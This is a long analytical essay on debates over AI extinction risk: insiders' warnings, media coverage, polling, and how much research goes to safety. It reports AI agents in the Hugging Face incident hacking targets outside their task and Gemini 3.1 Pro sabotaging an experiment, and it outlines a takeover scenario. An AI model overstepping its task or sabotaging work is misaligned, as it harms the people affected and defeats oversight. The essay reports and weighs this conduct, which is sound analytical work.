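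The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, blamed OpenAI's security. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, its engineers had mistakenly left a route to the internet open, and people could have stopped the agents at any time if they had been paying attention. These failures explain how the agents got the opportunity to hack, but not why they used it on targets outside their task, which is what worries Amodei. Mitchell's point about stopping the agents also depends on people paying attention, which those who fear a loss of control do not usually assume.

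None of this produces a figure of 10%. Ball complained that nobody had asked Hubinger where his number came from and that it seemed "plucked out of thin air". Hubinger has no special way of measuring the odds of extinction. But as head of alignment science, he ought to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and he said in the same post that it did not.

### How would it kill everyone?

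Marcus's main objection is that a hostile motive and great intelligence are not enough to annihilate humanity. He thinks the people who issue these warnings underestimate human beings and know nothing about war, and that somebody has to explain how the killing would work. Coxon had not tried to. The best attempt Marcus knew of was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

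Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it has acquired. Those goals may also differ from what training rewarded. Evolution, for example, favored people who ate energy-rich food, but people later invented calorie-free sweeteners. A system can behave well throughout training and pursue other goals once it has options its trainers never tested.

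Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would die because they were in a superintelligence's way, or because it used the land, energy and materials they needed to live. Engineers usually learn from failures, but in their view nobody would survive the first failure here to learn from it. They therefore conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they want a worldwide halt.

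The book also contains a fictional account of an AI that escapes from its developers and eventually wipes out humanity. Marcus found this part unconvincing, though he praised the book as a call to take AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general complaint well with a comparison to chess. A beginner who plays the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing what moves it will make. Anyone who could predict the moves would play as well as the program. A detailed story of human extinction will therefore always look contrived, because its author is less clever than the system in it.

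The reply is a good answer to a demand for the exact plan. But in chess both players start with the same pieces, and even the best program would lose to a good club player if it had only its king and pawns. A new superintelligence would have no army or factories, and would depend on power stations that people run. Marcus can reasonably ask whether it could win from such a position, even if nobody can predict its moves. The answer depends a lot on how much people have already handed over, since an AI that controlled much of the economy and its weapons would start from a stronger position.

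In a January 2026 essay, Amodei objected to another part of this kind of argument, the assumption that an AI would pursue a single narrow goal with complete devotion. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, answered that this was "a carefully argued conclusion" and not a hidden assumption. The conclusion may be carefully argued, but the models researchers can observe do not consistently behave this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, sabotaged an experiment and then admitted it when questioned.

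The claim in the book's title requires near-certainty at every step, and Marcus gives good reasons to doubt that. His objections weaken a 10% estimate much less, because it already allows a 90% chance that something in the argument is wrong or that people prevent the disaster. They weaken predictions of a permanent loss of control even less.

### The forecasting record of insiders

Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But he says journalists treat people who work in AI as gurus because they build the technology, even though most of their predictions have been wrong. In his October essay he found "remarkably" little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. He applies the same standard to optimistic predictions, such as Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which he says astonishes people who develop drugs.

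Journalists disagreed about how senior the two men were. Ball called them "mere foot soldiers", whereas Stanciuc described Hubinger as a "serving executive". Hubinger runs a research team, so he is neither a junior employee nor one of the people who decide how fast Anthropic moves.

Insiders have a better record on capabilities than Ball suggests. In Benjamin Todd's scorecard, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while outsiders were further off in the other direction. However, some insiders' forecasts of danger came much too early. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) recalled that some people now at Anthropic were worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a language model that looks quaint today. They worried mostly about misuse, such as fake news, rather than extinction. Such cases are a reason to discount an insider's sense of danger, but there are too few to show by how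 much.

Even if insiders are poor judges of the odds, others may not be good ones. Superforecasters, who have proven records, gave far lower probabilities of extinction, but they also badly underestimated AI progress. Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate applies to low estimates as well as high ones.

### Who gains from alarm?

Marcus thinks that a decade of warnings has mainly made AI companies richer and more powerful. He writes that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone cries that AI will kill us all. He adds that the people issuing the warnings have raised perhaps a billion dollars without producing a working solution to the core problem.

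The claim about investors is as doubtful now as it was in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT was the simpler explanation. But Marcus has a better case if he means that fear of AI inspired people to build it. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic to reduce the risk, hoping that a careful and successful company would push its rivals to be careful too. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. If the strategy fails, fear of AI will have produced one more strong competitor in the race.

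Companies could also gain from the remedies they propose. In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, and a sharp acceleration since the summer as AI did more of the work of building its successors. His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
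3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and attack, so researchers have something to work on, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yann LeCun had argued in the previous decade for waiting until there were real systems to learn from, and Amodei thinks those systems now exist.

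On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace. One suggested limit was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He rejected a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would carry on. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) nevertheless appeared under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!"

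David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture is an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. A company that can pay for auditors and withstand months of delay might welcome a law that a smaller rival could not afford to obey. Sacks had already told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

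A company that slows down alone may fall behind, and competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down together, which is why Amodei says that some kinds of coordination need government support. But Sacks has a point about the steps a company can take by itself, since neither Anthropic nor the other companies needed a law to let evaluators in.

Critics who want more regulation share Sacks's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. He notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent. Evaluators paid well by the company's backers would have a conflict of interest, while those earning a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk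 earn would soon apply for engineering jobs. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He says bank supervisors do better because the government requires banks to accept them.

Later events have answered part of this criticism. METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, published a harsh review of Anthropic's risk report in October, so its closeness to the company had not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. Amodei's November proposal would also give the evaluators legal backing, which Karpf had found missing. That makes the scheme look less like self-regulation, although Anthropic still wrote the first draft of its own rules.

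### Evidence of sincerity

Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. If he is right, the idea that the warnings are marketing is harder to defend, because a company that used fear as marketing would sound more alarmed in public than in private. In January, Amodei complained about "doomerism" and its quasi-religious language, but also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His public statements are consistent with Coxon's claim, but also with Amodei being moderately worried and saying so.

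So far the only evidence is testimony. Internal documents would be the best test, especially emails and board minutes from before the dispute. When lawsuits forced tobacco companies to open their files, the files showed that executives had privately accepted dangers they denied in public. Similar files from AI companies could show either private fear, as Coxon says, or a plan to use fear for publicity.

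What people give up is also informative. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as strongly. The 1,134 employees who signed the July letter risked less. They asked for the ability to slow AI down, not for an immediate slowdown, and many of them probably own shares in companies that new rules might protect. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders would need to see the figures to judge that claim.

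The details of a proposed law could be better evidence of a company's motives than an essay. A 90-day wait for every company would leave Anthropic's lead intact while its existing products kept earning money. If the wait applied only to the company with the strongest model, its rivals could catch up. A company that supported the second version, or accepted liability for harm under rules it did not write, would be harder to accuse of seeking regulatory capture.

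A warning is also more credible when it hurts the speaker. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a political liability. Amodei repeated his call for regulation five weeks later, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. This suggests that he wasn't just saying what pleased Washington, but the evidence is weak, since a company might accept short-term unpopularity in return for favourable laws later.

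Even a clear answer would not settle how dangerous AI is. Samrat X and Sharma point out that the bosses may be trying to fool everyone and AI may still kill everyone. Someone who sells fire alarms has a motive to say that a building's wiring is faulty, but it may be faulty anyway.

The motive behind a warning affects how much weight it deserves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is heading for catastrophe. If an executive would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it should leave the reader's estimate at 5%. If a researcher is three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real than when it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 14%. Self-interest can make a warning worthless as evidence, but that is no reason to lower the original estimate.

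The 10% figure Hubinger gave in a post on X rests entirely on his judgement, so a reader who distrusts him has little reason to use it. Claims about the Hugging Face attack depend less on one person's judgement, because outsiders can investigate what the agents did. METR examined the incident in August, and critics who doubt its independence can ask for another investigator to check its findings.

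## What the news reports and what the public fears

Researchers who counted what news outlets published found that doom did not dominate AI coverage, at least until late 2024. Critics who say it does usually cite a few memorable headlines.

### Counting the articles

The broadest count is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos. They collected English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and both open letters of 2023. They kept only articles from national news outlets that a fact-checking website had rated for political leaning. They could download 42,853 of these in full, from 27 countries. A language model then picked out the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk and sorted the harms into categories, and an article could fall into more than one category.

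| Kind of risk | Share of articles that reported any harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
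| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk, which is one in fourteen of the articles that reported harm and less than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. Of the articles that reported harm, 13.0% mentioned discrimination and 25.3% mentioned economic risks. These figures suggest that extinction had not driven biased algorithms out of the news, although they can't show how much more coverage bias would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

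To measure the language model's mistakes, the researchers compared its work with 1,060 examples that two of them had sorted by hand. In each category in the table, the model found at least 70% of the examples that belonged there. If it missed 30% of the existential risks and never flagged one wrongly, their true share would be about 10%, which is still small.

A bigger problem is that counting articles gives a magazine cover the same weight as a passing remark at the end of a story about chatbots, regardless of how many people read each one. Extinction could be rare in the news and still be the part readers remember, so the critics' impression of the headlines and the researchers' count could both be right. The sample also leaves out Latin America, news in other languages and most articles behind paywalls. It ends almost two years before Coxon resigned, so it can't show whether doom dominated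 the news in September 2026.

### Countries and politics

The same three researchers looked more closely at six countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used 31,252 articles from the same period, of which 12,385 reported harms. These are the shares of each country's articles that covered four kinds of risk:

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
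|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Another category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones. It covers AI catastrophe but also ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. In the 27-country study, which counted existential risks separately, they appeared in only 6.7% of North American articles about harm. Most of the 20% was therefore probably about systems that don't work properly.

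In this category, left-leaning outlets in the United States wrote about crude safeguards and unreliable systems, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping human control. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risks more often, in 9.1% of their articles about harm compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa.

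Allaham and colleagues also found that left- and right-leaning outlets could have opposite concerns within the same category of risk. Malicious use was the top risk in right-leaning American outlets, at 43.1%, and some of those stories accused the government of trying to "make AI woke". In the same category, left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied the language of the AI debate by using software to find groups of related words in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. Among the selected topics they list, the one labelled "existential risk" comes from Twitter and includes "take over" and "wipe out". The closest newspaper topics are a "dystopia" group full of science-fiction terms and a group about campaigns, in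 which "doomsday" appears near "autonomous weapons". When newspapers mentioned doom, they often seem to have mentioned it alongside films and killer robots, much as they did in 2014.

### One question since 2023

Opinion polls on AI are plentiful, but Our World in Data points out that comparable figures over a long period are rare. One of the few useful series comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. These are the shares who were very or somewhat concerned:

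| Survey | Concerned | What had recently been in the news |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | The pause letter |
| November 2023 | 43% | The extinction statement in May, the British summit in November |
| December 2024 | 36% | No comparable public warning |
| March 2025 | 37% | No comparable public warning |
| June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027* in April, the blackmail test in May |

At first sight, concern seems to rise when AI danger is in the news and fade afterwards. The November 2023 result doesn't fit this pattern well, because concern was slightly lower than in April even though the extinction statement had received far more attention than anything before it. That drop may be due to chance. YouGov's AI surveys typically have about 1,100 respondents, as YouGov (2026) did, and two surveys of that size can easily differ by four points when opinion hasn't changed. The fall to 36% and the rise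 to 43% are too large to dismiss as chance.

Public opinion changed, but five surveys in just over two years are too few to show whether the news caused it. Between March and June 2025, people read about blackmail and *AI 2027*, but they also used AI more, heard more about its effect on jobs and saw the models improve. In June, YouGov also found Americans increasingly likely to expect AI to harm society, so the rise in fear of extinction was part of a wider growth in pessimism about AI.

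Answers to a question unrelated to extinction followed a similar path. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. If a general feeling about AI explains both trends, stories about extinction may have little effect on either.

September 2026 is a slightly better test because the coverage was so intense. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53% at the end of September. Three weeks of headlines about extinction had not made people noticeably more pessimistic about AI in daily life, and most of the rise in pessimism came before them. Fear of extinction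 could still have risen, since a person may find AI useful at work and dread what it will become.

The public can also influence the press, because editors print more about a danger when readers already worry about it. Finding out which way the influence runs would require surveying the same people many times and recording what they read. Experiments such as Hoes and Gilardi's avoid this problem because researchers choose what each participant reads, but they can't show whether the small rise in concern they found would last.

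### Liberals and conservatives part ways

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. In September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, but only 44% of conservatives were. A wave of frightening news that affected everyone should have raised concern in both groups, so this result makes it harder to believe that news coverage alone explains public fear.

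People don't all read the same news, but in the content studies right-leaning outlets mentioned extinction more often, and conservatives are the group whose concern didn't rise. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more coverage produces more fear, because those studies end in 2024 and the outlets may have changed since.

Politics is a more likely explanation. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that this would give China an advantage, and people often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that attitudes to AI in general have also changed along party lines. In late 2024, Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%.

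Some of the gap existed before September. In March 2026, YouGov asked an almost identical question about "a technology" ending the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. After Coxon's resignation, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The two questions are too different to show how much the gap grew.

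Democrats and Republicans are closer on what to do. In an October poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, a concern that crossed party lines (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Most Democrats and Republicans also agreed that the government should protect workers. A conservative who finds extinction far-fetched can still want AI to slow down to protect jobs.

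### Concerned, likely or at risk

Poll results on AI risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A few months earlier, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. The gap mostly reflects the difference between worrying about a possibility and thinking it likely, rather than a near tripling of fear over the summer.

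| Who asked, and when | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

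Someone who puts the chance of AI ending humanity at 2% can say both that extinction is unlikely and that they are very concerned, because the loss would be enormous. Quinnipiac would count this person among the 73%, and Jain would leave them out of the 27%. If a pollster asked whether there was some risk, they would say yes.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person is worried, given how likely they think the outcome is, or that they think the outcome would be terrible if it happened. Almost everybody should be concerned about human extinction in the second sense. Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with, because a system that "could potentially threaten" survival may never do any damage, whereas YouGov asks about AI that *will* end the human race.

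The word "likely" has problems of its own, though it looks more precise. YouGov's 2023 question listed nine possible causes of extinction, and 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. If a quarter of the population gives that answer about an alien invasion, the 44% for AI can't be a considered forecast. The alien invasion figure also shows that people can express such a fear without serious news coverage to prompt it.

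The lower figure of 27% in 2026 comes from a different survey, which polled registered voters instead of all adults, so it doesn't mean people had grown calmer. It does show that even two questions about likelihood can produce very different numbers. Ideally, pollsters would ask for a probability and a date.

In September, the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) covered what appears to be the same Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

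Other polls that month covered less extreme harms than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from a crashed car to a war. The headline reported only that respondents wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the Associated Press poll with similar care.

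Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So the 73% who are worried about human survival include many people whose main fear is a terrorist or a government using AI, rather than losing control of it.

Many people who use AI also fear it. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. By August 2026, the Rutgers survey found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in general, nearly the same as the share of all Americans, which was half. Younger people use AI more, which may explain part of the 2023 difference, but neither result supports the idea that people will worry less as they become familiar with AI.

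### An hour with the argument

Even if headlines have only small effects, a longer and better argument might have larger ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke to about 180 people. He talked for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

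Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers the researchers could match, the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The size of that shift is mostly a result of using wide ranges. Using the middle of each range, the average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

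Newcomers to the subject changed their minds the most:

| How much people already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two experts (20%) lowered their estimate, which is too few to conclude much from. The pattern among everyone else is stronger. One explanation is that the argument persuades people who haven't heard the replies to it. Another is that people who knew the subject had already taken the argument into account, so they had no reason to change their estimates.

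Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so its estimates don't represent the public's. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The answers were anonymous, but after listening to him for an hour, some people may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

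Even so, persuasion had a limited effect in the study. An hour with one of the people most committed to warning about AI risk moved a sympathetic audience by six points on average. If the public's fear changes much faster than that, people are probably reacting to more than the argument.

### Fear without priority

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the exact words of the 2023 extinction statement. Agreement was 93% before the talk and 96% afterwards. When YouGov put the same sentence to 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed, but only about 40% did in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

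People can say they fear AI without treating it as a priority. In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters in the early summer of 2026, only 6% chose AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought that AI would probably make humanity extinct but left it out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

The claim in Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A parent who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care a great deal about AI. The question also didn't specify when extinction would happen, and someone who expects it in two hundred years has good reason to vote on more immediate concerns, such as rent. Others may doubt that any politician could prevent it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party handles AI better, so even a frightened voter would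 find it hard to choose between them.

But the gap is also a reason to doubt that all 27% meant what they said. Most people who really believed their children would probably die because of AI would surely put it among their top two concerns. Some of the 27% must have been expressing unease about AI in the strongest terms the poll offered. The surveys of AI researchers showed a similar gap between the risk they estimate and the risk they worry about most.

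Jobs are a more immediate concern. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he worried most that self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35 would take jobs, including his own. Worry about jobs was growing well before September, particularly among the young, according to a survey from that June reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). In the October poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

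These people want safety rules even if the issue won't decide their vote. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Because the question included a trade-off, the answer is more informative than simple approval, but slower development is hardly a sacrifice for the majority who already think AI is moving too fast. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down.

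A government that wanted to regulate AI or pay for more safety research would therefore meet little public resistance. It would also lose few votes by doing nothing, as long as voters rank AI so far below other issues.

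## How much AI research is about safety

Most AI researchers want society to give safety research more priority. To show how little it gets now, people usually cite the figure that 2% of AI research concerns safety, which comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's count of safety research includes much work unrelated to superintelligence and ends before most of the field's recent growth.

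### Where the 2% comes from

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, only 2% of about 1.5 million articles on AI. The yearly number of safety articles more than quadrupled in that time. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that from 2017 to 2021 the share was 5% for American authors and 1% for Chinese authors. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The share was still about 2%, because AI research as a whole had grown too.

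ETO used software to identify safety research because there were over a million articles, too many for people to read. Staff at the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO first marked a sample of articles as safety research or not. ETO then wrote rules of thumb, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used the rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, tested it on held-back articles, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database. The classifier sometimes flags articles that aren't about safety, so ETO calls its totals estimates.

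The staff used ETO's deliberately broad definition of safety research, which is work on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". That includes alignment and the control of AI systems, but also fairness, explainability (showing why a model made a decision) and robustness to noisy data. The definition would cover a paper on a credit-scoring program that discriminates by race, but it would exclude polls of AI researchers, a study of whether AI might eventually destabilise governments, and most public policy research.

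The share of research on existential risk was almost certainly smaller than 2%, since some of the most prominent topics ETO found were gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from).

Semafor pointed out that ETO's parent centre had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety. ETO's choice of definition is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to make the field look neglected, because a narrower definition would have produced an even lower figure.

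### Three conferences since 2019

A more recent count covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
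| 2026 so far | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A language model used titles and abstracts to assign each of the 55,794 papers since 2019 to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Much of what ETO counted as safety research is therefore not counted as AI safety here.

The people who ran the classification revised the model's instructions until the results seemed to fit their criteria. They published the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can look up a doubtful case. But they gave no error rate when they announced the results, and they admit that the borders between classes are fuzzy. Some of the rise could also come from a change in wording, if authors now write "safety" in an abstract where they would once have written "robustness". It is hard to believe that either problem could produce a 25-fold increase.

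The conference share is now four times ETO's figure, even though its definition is narrower. Most of the difference comes from the dates, because ETO's 2% describes research from several years ago. The conference shares were below 2% in 2022 and 2023, as one would expect from a narrower definition, then rose sharply. Some of the difference probably also comes from the setting, since ETO's total includes articles from far outside the leading conferences.

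### How much of it looks ahead

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest subject in the conference count, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. The next largest are alignment training, with 457; adversarial robustness, or resisting inputs designed to fool a model, with 298; and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults, with 286. A lot of this work is about today's chatbots.

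No classifier has sorted these papers by whether they aim at long-term problems, but their subjects allow a rough estimate of how many do. The people who counted the papers considered scoring each one's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models were bad at it and that even human judgements could contradict each other.

A strict definition of safety research includes only subjects that matter mainly if AI systems become dangerous or hard to supervise: overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring, scheming, control, the theory of agents, and building misaligned models to study. A generous definition adds all research on interpretability and alignment training.

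| What counts as long-term work | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers | Implied share of all 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict version | 347 | 15% | 1.2% |
| Generous version | 1,461 | 63% | 5.2% |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 100% | 8.3% |

The last column assumes that 2026 has the same mix of subjects as the whole period. Almost no papers in the early years covered scheming or monitoring, so the strict figure is probably a little low. The generous figure is surely too high, because many papers on alignment training are about making today's chatbots more useful. The true share is between 1% and 5%.

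Some of the subjects most relevant to the argument for existential risk hardly appear at the main conferences. Only nine papers in eight years were about control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to sabotage it. Much of that research appears in reports and blog posts instead, so the conference count understates how much has been done.

### What the companies publish

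AI companies know the most about the strongest models, so their choice of research topics matters more than their number of papers suggests. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) had a language model classify the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's research blog, 86 posts on Anthropic's, and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

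Readers found good reasons not to rank the companies this way. Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect how it divides its work on language models. The most serious problem is that all three companies keep most of their research on making models more capable secret but have less reason to hide safety research, so safety's share of their published research could be far higher than its share of all their research. Finke said his measurement was accurate but had a dubious connection to what he wanted to know.

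Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a study for the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, they classified 1,178 of these papers, or 12.5%, as research on safety and reliability. After they adjusted for how many of each paper's authors worked where, the share was 16% at the companies and 12% at the universities.

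The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues found far less research on what happens once people use the models. Only 4% of all company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. Six company papers were about AI's influence on people's behaviour, and no papers from either group covered addiction or users forming relationships with chatbots, though companies were already facing lawsuits over this. University researchers did nearly all the work on bias.

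These figures depend on keyword searches of titles and abstracts, so a paper on bad medical advice that never mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance there would not have counted as medical. But the gap is too wide for missing keywords to explain all of it. Strauss and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that companies hold the records of how people use their products, and publishing evidence of harm could expose them to lawsuits.

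They also blame "x-risk" ideology for drawing companies away from present problems. Counting papers cannot test this version of the distraction hypothesis, because a company with no interest in extinction would have the same commercial reasons to avoid studying its own liabilities. Much of the companies' safety research focuses on neither present problems nor extinction. It aims to make today's models follow instructions and to check in a laboratory that they do, which may leave too few researchers studying either addiction or loss of control.

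### Staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If the field has kept growing at the rates the analysis found, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, the total would now be close to 1,400.

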